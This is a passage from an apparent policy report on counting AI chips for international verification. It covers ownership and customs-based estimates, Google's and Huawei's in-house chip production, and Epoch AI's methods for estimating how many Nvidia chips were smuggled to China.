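"Other" is what remains after the named owners' chips are subtracted, so errors elsewhere end up in it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had given Oracle's Nvidia chips their own entry without properly subtracting them from "Other". The double count had added about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the total. Uncertainty intervals would not have covered this error, because the simulation behind them varies prices and shares, not the subtraction itself. After the correction, the owners' total was again in line with Epoch's separate database of sales. An official inventory would also need a total built from sales, which the sum of the declarations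 would have to match.

The correction may also affect the 71 per cent share, which the institute published on 14 April, the day before it logged the correction. If it calculated that share from the inflated total, the five companies' true share would be closer to 75 per cent.

Even when the ranges for two companies overlap, it may be clear which one owns more chips. Part of each range reflects uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, which moves both estimates up or down together. Epoch AI explains that the overlap may vanish once the total is held constant.

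### Legal sales to China

For several years Nvidia's sales to China were easier to estimate than its sales to almost anyone else, because it made special models for that market. After the American export controls of October 2022, it sold China the A800 and H800, slower versions of the A100 and H100. The US government banned both a year later. Nvidia then sold the H20 from February 2024 until April 2025. Revenue from each of these models was in effect revenue from China. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue while their sale was legal.

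China probably bought 1,495,352 H20s, equal to 223,658 H100e, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The figure is built from estimated prices, so it is less precise than it looks, but its size is plausible. Analysts quoted by Reuters put 2024 sales at about 1 million, and the spring 2025 revenue adds around 400,000. ChinaTalk also warns that H100e understates the H20, which is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because of its fast memory. Those 1.5 million chips would therefore be a small holding under a limit on training but a larger one under a limit on running models.

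This changed in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, the most powerful AI chip yet cleared for sale there (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Nvidia sells the H200 all over the world, so the model name no longer shows which country a chip was sold to. For these chips, that information has to come from licence files and company statements.

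Reuters, as relayed by Crawford, reported that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The stockpile alone had more than two and a half times the computing power of all the H20s. Nvidia had pulled the H200 out of the Chinese market that same month, according to seldon.report's *19 November 2026* (2026). The digest also covers a new American rule that requires approval for advanced chips that foundries make for Chinese designers. If the rule lasts, American licence files will include a group of chips that earlier exemptions had kept out.

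### What customs data add

The owners database covers companies and leaves out places. In October 2026 the institute added a database of AI chip imports, which estimates where chips went from customs records and figures for domestic production. The logic follows the stock account:

chips that stayed in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production

Domestic production has to be in the sum because a Huawei chip made and installed in China never passes through customs.

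Customs agencies classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of product codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. None of these codes is specific to AI chips, so analysts use substitutes. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses 854231, the code for processors and controllers, for chips and 847180, a code for computer units, for servers. Both are far too broad. The world imported $304 billion of goods under 854231 in 2023, including processors for phones, cars and washing machines. That is about eight times Nvidia's compute revenue for roughly the same year. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* accordingly calls its own "AI-related" group of codes an editorial choice.

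The same chip can also change customs codes. It may leave one country as a processor or a circuit board and enter the next inside a server. Adding both entries counts the chip twice, so subtracting re-exports is especially important for countries that assemble servers.

Price helps separate AI servers from other machines. A server with eight H100s sells for about $280,000, many times the price of an ordinary one, so a shipment with a very high value per unit or per kilogram probably contains AI chips. This method fails when a trader misstates the value or mixes goods in one shipment. Price also doesn't reliably distinguish an H100 from an H200, and the conversion from dollars to H100e depends on which model was shipped.

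According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports the American figure. It used a dataset of individual large computing sites and found about 75 per cent of their performance in the United States. It put China's share at 15 per cent, 1.5 times the customs-based estimate. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the study appeared in April 2025 and the world's stock tripled that year. Coverage is another likely cause. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in its charts of AI clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can see so little of China's computing infrastructure.

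The 72 per cent of chips located in the United States and the 71 per cent owned by five American companies only partly overlap, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and other owners have chips in the United States.

Customs records can sometimes identify a buyer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Southeast Asian trade data and other records, without a subpoena, to trace imports of Nvidia products worth $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025 to a single company. This kind of tracing can identify the importer and the value of the goods, but not which building the chips are in now.

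### Why the country on the invoice is often the wrong one

Suppose Larch Leasing of Norland orders more servers through a purchasing office in Singapore, which receives the bill. A factory in Taiwan builds the servers and ships them to a warehouse in Malaysia, and from there they go by road or air to Pike Cloud's halls in Sudland. An analyst could honestly record the sale under any of these five countries, but an inspector needs to know where the servers ended up, which is Sudland.

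Nvidia's July 2025 filing assigned $10.156 billion, or 22 per cent of revenue, to Singapore because Nvidia sent the bills there. The October filing instead assigned revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, as EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* reports. Neither method shows where the chips went, and the former SEC lawyer, John Reed Stark, criticised the newer one for this. Headquarters are arguably more useful to someone who wants to know who controls the chips, but the change means outsiders can no longer follow the Singapore figure from one quarter to the next.

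Nvidia's Singapore operation earned $104 billion from outside customers in 2025, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have asked the company to explain by 14 December 2026 why it stopped reporting Singapore sales (Pritchard, *Wyden and Warren Ask NVIDIA Why It Stopped Reporting Singapore Sales*, 2026).

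Taiwan presents a similar problem, because many of Nvidia's customers there build servers for companies elsewhere. Nvidia used to publish an estimate of where these customers' data-centre equipment ended up. It no longer does, although customers headquartered in Taiwan now bring in over a quarter of its revenue, according to *Выручка NVIDIA от тайваньских клиентов достигла $30 млрд за квартал* on the Russian site PlayGround.ru.

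These changes partly support the claim that records get worse with time, but less than they might seem to, because the invoices and shipping lists still exist and a government could demand them. However, the public can check less of the record than before, and the estimates of owners and countries depend on the part it can check.

Customs figures are based on where goods are shipped, not where they are billed, so they avoid the Singapore problem. But a country's records may list a transit stop as the destination, and the two ends of a route may disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz links this gap to smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs figures can also mislead when nothing is concealed. Hong Kong is part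 of China but has its own customs service, so the H200s there count as outside China in the trade figures.

### Strong on totals, weak on addresses

Public records are most reliable for the world total. Nvidia's auditors check its revenue, its chief executive has confirmed the rough number of chips, and the supply of wafers, packaging and memory limits how many there could be. Many of the errors described above also don't affect a world total. If the researchers credit Meta with chips that Google bought, or Singapore with chips that went to Sudland, the total stays the same. Smuggling doesn't change it either, since Nvidia booked the revenue when it sold the chips to their first buyer.

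National figures don't have that protection, and figures for single owners are even less reliable, as the two numbers for Meta show. Sales and customs records provide almost no information about individual sites. Epoch AI's separate database of large data centres gives locations, but in early 2026 Epoch said it still covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

The world total could still help inspectors check whether declarations are complete. If every state declared its chips and the declarations added up to 12 million H100e when vendors had sold 20 million, a large number of chips would be missing. A smaller omission would be hidden by the error in the total. An error of 15 per cent on 20 million is 3 million H100e, while 200,000 hidden H100s, or 1 per cent of the total, could reach the banned level of training in under an hour and a half. To find a gap that small, inspectors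 would need the vendors' own shipping lists, with serial numbers, and matching records from each later buyer.

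## Counting in-house and domestically made chips

Inspectors can match a seller's shipping list with a buyer's records only if there was a sale. Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and puts most of them in its own data centres, so for those chips there is no customer invoice and no sale to report to investors. Huawei sells some of its Ascend chips and keeps others, but more and more of the factories, buyers and paperwork are in China, where outsiders can't inspect them.

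An in-house chip still appears in the records of the foundry, the makers of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the partner that usually helps turn the design into a finished circuit. The designer's own accounts are less useful. According to Epoch AI, TPUs made up only $12–13 billion of Google's more than $90 billion in capital spending in 2025. Nvidia's inventory works as a check, since it includes chips made but not yet sold, but Epoch AI gets no useful information from Google's and Amazon's inventories because outside partners handle the manufacturing. A site's power capacity limits how much hardware it can run but doesn't show which chips it has.

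### Google's TPUs

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google designs the overall architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. There is an invoice after all, but only Broadcom and Google see it. Epoch AI therefore works from Broadcom's published revenue:

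TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom chips' share × Google's share ÷ average price

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Its executives said custom processors made up 65 to 70 per cent of this and networking parts the rest, which puts custom processors at $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, so Google spent roughly $7–7.5 billion. The same calculation for 2025, when revenue was $20 billion, gives about $12 billion from Google. That figure has weaker support because Google's share of about 90 per cent comes from analysts rather than another customer's accounts.

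Neither company publishes a price. The researchers add up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, then allow for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60 per cent margin, $10,000 at 50 per cent and $14,300 at 65 per cent. Outside estimates of its price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The mix of models affects the count even more. Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips at $4,100 each, or 1 million TPUv7s at $12,000. Epoch AI's split between models relies heavily on conversations with experts. The error is smaller when chips are counted by computing power, at about 2.7 million H100e for the TPUv6e and 2.3 million for the TPUv7, because the TPUv7 costs three times as much as the TPUv6e and is two and a half times as fast.

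In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), Venkat Somala and Josh You of Epoch AI apply this approach to the third quarter of 2026. They estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The average chip was worth 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a TPUv7. That fits CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reports that Broadcom had begun production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i.

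Broadcom's accounts allow a rough check of the estimate. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third financial quarter, which ended around the start of August, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom processors still made up 65 to 70 per cent of that revenue, they brought in $10.9–11.7 billion, of which $1.3–2.1 billion would have come from Broadcom's other custom-chip customers. The estimate is plausible, though the two quarters don't line up exactly and the newest TPUs may cost more.

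The method depends on Google being the only buyer of TPUs, and that is changing. *TPUv7*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Google has begun selling TPU systems to outside customers, including the AI developer Anthropic, which wants at least a million TPUs. Anthropic also expects about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, with Broadcom supplying the infrastructure, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Epoch AI still credits every TPU to Google but plans to revisit this.

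An outside sale makes a TPU easier for an auditor to trace, because a second company has a record of it. But it makes public estimates harder. If Broadcom sells whole racks, the other equipment in them will inflate the count, as complete servers do for Nvidia. It may also be less obvious who owns the chips. CRN reports that the finance companies Apollo and Blackstone are helping to fund Anthropic's hardware, so a company set up by lenders could legally own the chips that Anthropic uses.

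A count based only on Broadcom's revenue could also miss some TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) names the Taiwanese firm MediaTek as a second design partner on the TPUv7, and TPUs that Google ordered through MediaTek would not appear in Broadcom's figures.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Outside estimates of Amazon's Trainium chips can be far off.Design is done by an Amazon subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and its outside partners reportedly earn much less from the work than Broadcom does from TPUs, so payments to partners are of little use in estimating the number of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was nearly 80 per cent too high, whereas Epoch AI's Nvidia counts were off by 8 and 15 per cent.

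The researchers had fairly good evidence for two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that together these held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. But to estimate the national fleet, the researchers had to guess how much of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was at the two sites, and how much of Amazon's whole fleet Anthropic used. One version of the calculation, with wide ranges for both guesses, gives 1.3 to 2.7 million chips, a range that just includes the true figure. Amazon's number is also slightly ambiguous, because a chip that has "landed" could be running or merely delivered.

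Estimates of Amazon's older chips are further apart. Omdia's figures imply about a million in 2024, while SemiAnalysis's imply about 200,000. The disagreement matters less than it seems because each older chip has only about 30 per cent of a Trainium2's computing power.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has disclosed little about its Maia chips. Epoch AI leaves both out of its totals, along with AI chips from Intel and several start-ups, and judges that all the chips it omits probably make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Ten per cent of 20 million H100e is 2 million, which is more than most estimates of the combined power of all the AI chips Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025.

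### Huawei's supply of dies

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to the 805,000 in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, and Epoch AI uses 800,000. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, the low and high figures are compatible, and about three-quarters of the year's chips depended on foreign parts.

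Many of the foreign dies came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around American export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million worth of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. Longterm Wiki, citing Reuters, puts the number of dies at about 3 million. The two figures are consistent. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size Huawei used, for a total of 4 million. If three-quarters passed their tests, 3 million would work.

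Those dies could have supplied all the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025. The figures add up to 600,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs, which have two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies, 600,000 fewer than it got from TSMC. But SMIC, China's leading foundry, was also making Ascend dies, and each one that Huawei used let it keep a TSMC die in storage. Outsiders don't know how many SMIC made, so they can't work out how many TSMC dies remain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use the last of them in 2026.

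SMIC's own output depends heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those processors work, the same defect rate gives a yield of 12 per cent for a die of 800 square millimetres. By the same formula, the yield would be 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 square millimetres each, and 35 per cent for dies of 400 square millimetres. The higher yield of smaller dies probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres.

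On these assumptions, one wafer provides enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. If the phone processor's yield were 80 per cent instead of 70, the same wafer would provide enough for 37. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had set aside for Huawei could still be wrong about the number of chips by nearly half. The number of wafers is uncertain too. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC gives a relatively small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors are better business, and warns that this could change quickly.

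### Huawei's supply of memory

In 2026 a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's output more than a shortage of dies. Chinese companies bought large amounts from abroad in late 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and have been using it up since. Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Memory (million GB) |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile: 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208.0 |
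| Huawei's assumed share, 80 per cent | 166.4 |
| Used by the end of 2025, including packaging losses | 121.6 |
| Left for 2026 | 44.8 |

After further packaging losses, the remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. Huawei could make 150,000 chips with a 70 per cent share and 410,000 with 90 per cent.

The researchers then raise the figure from 280,000 to 430,000 because they think Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and therefore saved part of its stockpile. They infer the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and call the estimate highly speculative. Their full forecast for 2026 has four parts.

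| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Evidence for the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, plus the effect of smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | Assumed shares and past use |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Analysts' estimates of factory capacity |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue |

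The total of 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100e, matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. But the second and fourth rows, which account for a third of the chips and over 40 per cent of the computing power, depend on stocks and smuggling that outsiders cannot observe.

### What satellite images add at Horinger

Huawei runs a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with chips it owns. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has few cooling towers on its roofs, so the researchers ruled it out as a site for powerful AI chips. They found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones. Based on the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that these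 buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

The images also helped show which buildings were running. Vapour rose from a cooling tower at one building, and coloured smears at others showed that the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings were in use by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first to June 2025 and estimates the combined power of all three at 170 megawatts. That figure assumes about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development zone.

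Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building received whatever Huawei had been selling four months earlier. They estimated 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The choice of chip makes a large difference, since the same 170 megawatts could run roughly 140,000 H100s at about 1.2 kilowatts each.

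Horinger can't independently confirm the estimates of Huawei's sales, because its chip mix was inferred from them. But the case shows that an outsider can find a large site, date its expansion and put a ceiling on what it holds. The researchers estimate that the site had taken 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold. Their broad search of major Chinese hubs found only two other sites likely to match it. Even if both are full of Ascends, the three sites together would hold only a little over a quarter of the computing power of all the Ascends sold by March 2026, and the rest would be at unidentified sites.

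News reports can fill some gaps. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI forecasts for 2026, so either the installation will run into 2027 or other buyers will get very few.

### Cambricon and other Chinese makers

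Cambricon's chips are much easier to count than Huawei's because Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is a listed company. It reported selling 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of them were small, cheap chips for other devices, by dividing the 2025 revenue from those chips by an average price estimated from 2024 sales. The remaining 110,000 or so were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip.

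Cambricon's revenue data are also consistent with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 25,000 Siyuan 590s. Cambricon reported that one customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79 per cent of its revenue that year. According to separate reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which is 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate. The chip's speed is less certain than its sales, because Epoch AI based its rating of 0.26 H100e on incomplete public specifications.

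Estimates for other makers rest on thinner evidence. ChinaTalk estimates 470,000 chips for Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, 200,000 for Baidu's Kunlunxin and 160,000 for Hygon. Most of these chips are weak, so together they amount to only about 123,000 H100e. T-Head and Kunlunxin also supply their own parent companies, so their chips can be both in-house and Chinese. Several smaller makers plan to go public, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to improve the count.

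ChinaTalk estimates a total of about 904,000 H100e for all Chinese makers, with a 90 per cent interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

### How far these chips weaken traceability

Google's and Amazon's chips only slightly weaken the claim that today's stock can be traced. They are hard for the public to count, but an auditor with legal powers might find them easier to count than Nvidia's. TSMC has order and shipping records for them, and most go straight to one owner rather than through the distributors and resellers where records of Nvidia's chips tend to break off. A large batch would also be hard to hide from the memory makers. For example, 800,000 TPUv7s with 192 GB each need about 154 million GB of HBM. At $15 per GB, that would cost $2.3 billion, equal to a fifth of the world's HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025.

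Chips whose whole supply chain is in China are an exception. SMIC, Huawei and buyers such as DeepSeek may well keep serial numbers and invoices as carefully as American firms do, and inspectors could use them if Beijing cooperated. But the Chinese government controls access to all of those records. If it deliberately understated the stock, inspectors could not check its figure against a foreign supplier's records.

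Many of the Ascends made so far fall between these cases, because they contain foreign parts. TSMC's records should show how many wafers it delivered to Sophgo, and Samsung's should show how much HBM it sold to Chinese buyers before the controls. Inspectors could use these records to set an upper limit on how many chips Huawei could have made from those parts, but not to find out what is left in its warehouses. This check is already becoming less useful, because about two-thirds of the Ascends in the 2026 forecast use memory that is probably Chinese.

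ChinaTalk's estimate is less than 5 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, although Huawei's 2026 production alone would roughly double that amount. But the uncertainty is already large in absolute terms, since ChinaTalk's low and high estimates are 540,000 H100e apart.

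## Estimating smuggled and transshipped chips

Outsiders struggle to count Chinese-made chips because they can't see the records. Records of smuggled chips are often good but give the wrong location. Nvidia may know when it shipped an H100, which server maker bought it and who bought the server, without knowing that the server is now in Shanghai.

Diversion is the movement of a chip away from its declared buyer, place or use. Transshipment is shipment through a third country. Most transshipment is ordinary trade, but it sometimes hides the goods' final destination. Nearly all the public evidence concerns Nvidia chips that went to China in breach of the American export controls introduced in October 2022.

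### Where the record stops being true

Some buyers name a false end user, so the sales record has the right model, quantity and price but the wrong user from the start. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with misleading Dell and Supermicro about who would use their servers (Taipei Times, 2025). The charges in this Nvidia-linked case have since grown to cover four people and four companies (Hsiao, 2026). *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, describes a US indictment from October 2026 that alleges the same kind of deception involving more than $300 million of servers.

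Other chips pass through real data centres outside China. A cloud company buys servers, installs some and sends the rest on. The invoice, the customs entry and an inspector's first report can all be accurate when written, but they become out of date when the chips leave the building.

Small resellers are a third route. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. The server maker's records are accurate but end at its own customer, and the false or missing entry occurs in a later sale. CNAS expects larger volumes to go through cloud companies, which can buy directly from server makers.

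A diverted chip normally keeps its serial number, so the old records become useful again if someone finds the chip. In November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai had first gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that the system held 72 Blackwell chips and that Chinese documents indicate it had served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million.

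Those loan papers are one example of the records smuggled chips leave in China, where selling them is legal. Chinese tax invoices showed about 300 servers with restricted chips, worth $92 million, at a single company (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*). C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. An inspector with access to Chinese tax files could probably find far more.

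### The Megaspeed gap

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, quickly became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 of them, worth $4.6 billion, according to customs data obtained by Bloomberg and summarised in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, treats the other 50,000 chips as possibly diverted.

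Such a gap can have innocent causes. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders were still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park, and a catalogue of installed servers would omit those. Nvidia would also have missed any chips delivered after its visits. A mismatch in units could produce a large gap too, because Nvidia has sometimes counted dies instead of chips, though nothing suggests that Bloomberg confused the two.

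Nvidia said its inspections had accounted for every chip, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department on 16 November 2026 (US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. No charges against the company had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

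On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke its laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

Days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The link alone doesn't show that those chips came from the missing 50,000. Better evidence may come from Malaysia, where the trade ministry is checking with customs whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based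 Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Megaspeed has also announced an audit of its restricted chips (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). If the auditors match serial numbers with Nvidia's shipping lists, they could largely settle the question.

### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed servers on to China. The front company doesn't appear to be Megaspeed, so the two cases probably don't overlap.

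How much reached China is less clear. According to Epoch AI, the only servers that the indictment explicitly says reached China are $510 million worth shipped in April and May 2025. But it says that brokers diverted "most of the servers" that the front company ordered for the defendants. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

The case is still an allegation. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that prosecutors had yet to prove most of the allegations it had collected. The Departments of Commerce and Justice said in their November statement that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but the departments did not name Supermicro or report any verdicts.

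### Counting from known cases

Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), make up nearly 90 per cent of the H100e total. Seven of the other ten involve fewer than 3,000 chips each.

The case total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because nobody has discovered every scheme. The estimate corrects for both:

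smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

For the first correction, the researchers count anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. They also apply a general discount for the accuracy of the reports, with a median of 80 per cent. For the second, they assume that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling.

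The result is a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying the median by the detection rate shows that roughly 130,000 H100e of the original 282,000 remain after the discounts. Keeping that figure fixed and changing only the detection rate gives very different totals:

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,300,000 |
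| 24.5 per cent | 530,000 |
| 60 per cent | 220,000 |
| 80 per cent | 160,000 |

The detection rate therefore accounts for most of the range, but Epoch AI gives two versions of it. The main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, whereas a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The simulation probably used the footnote's version. Epoch AI describes some of its other inputs as lognormal, and the median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. The square root of 10 × 60 is 24.5, which matches the footnote's median, while the square root of 10 × 80 is 28.3. The discrepancy has little effect on the upper end of the estimate, which depends on the 10 per cent figure in both versions, but the wider interval would reduce the lower end from about 220,000 to 160,000.

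Neither version comes from data on chips. Epoch AI bases the rate partly on evidence that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. Large schemes are also probably easier to find than small ones, so authorities could detect a higher share of smuggled chips than of smuggling schemes.

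Prosecutors say a Texas businessman used a Houston shell company to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo over eight months, according to The Wire China. The policy analyst Lennart Heim noted that this happened in the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in the usual transit countries, and asked how many similar schemes there were.

Investigators also tend to find smuggling late. In the cases that *5G CATS* describes, they reconstructed the shipments from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Epoch AI published its estimate only four months after the end of 2025, so some of that year's schemes had probably not been discovered yet. Waiting could therefore improve a baseline in this respect, as long as companies keep the records.

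Epoch AI says its total of 282,000 H100e from known cases is not a minimum, because the allegations behind it may prove false. The total falls to about 100,000 if Megaspeed's chips all turn out to be in Malaysia and only $1.25 billion worth of Supermicro's servers reached China. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET treated the known cases as a minimum in his interview with Tavenner, where he said that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. The actual total would be twice the known total at 50 per cent and ten times the known total at 90 per cent.

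### Counting sellers in China

The second method starts at the other end of the trade, with the people who sell smuggled chips in China:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips that go through vendors

Newspapers supplied most of the evidence. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Based on such reports, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when less reporting was available. It generally assumes a vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

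For 2024, the same square-root rule gives midpoints of about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Some Chinese companies probably import chips without a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the chips, which raises the total to about 146,000.

Sales per vendor are the weakest input, because the high estimate is nearly 60 times the low one. A change in demand or enforcement affects all vendors at once, so Epoch AI gives them a shared source of variation as well as individual ones. If their sales varied only independently, the high and low ones would largely cancel out across 75 vendors. Epoch AI also allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the US had banned the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, one seller handled nearly $400 million worth of chips.

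The method could overcount if shops advertise chips they don't have or if several shops offer the same stock. CNAS ran into this problem when it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

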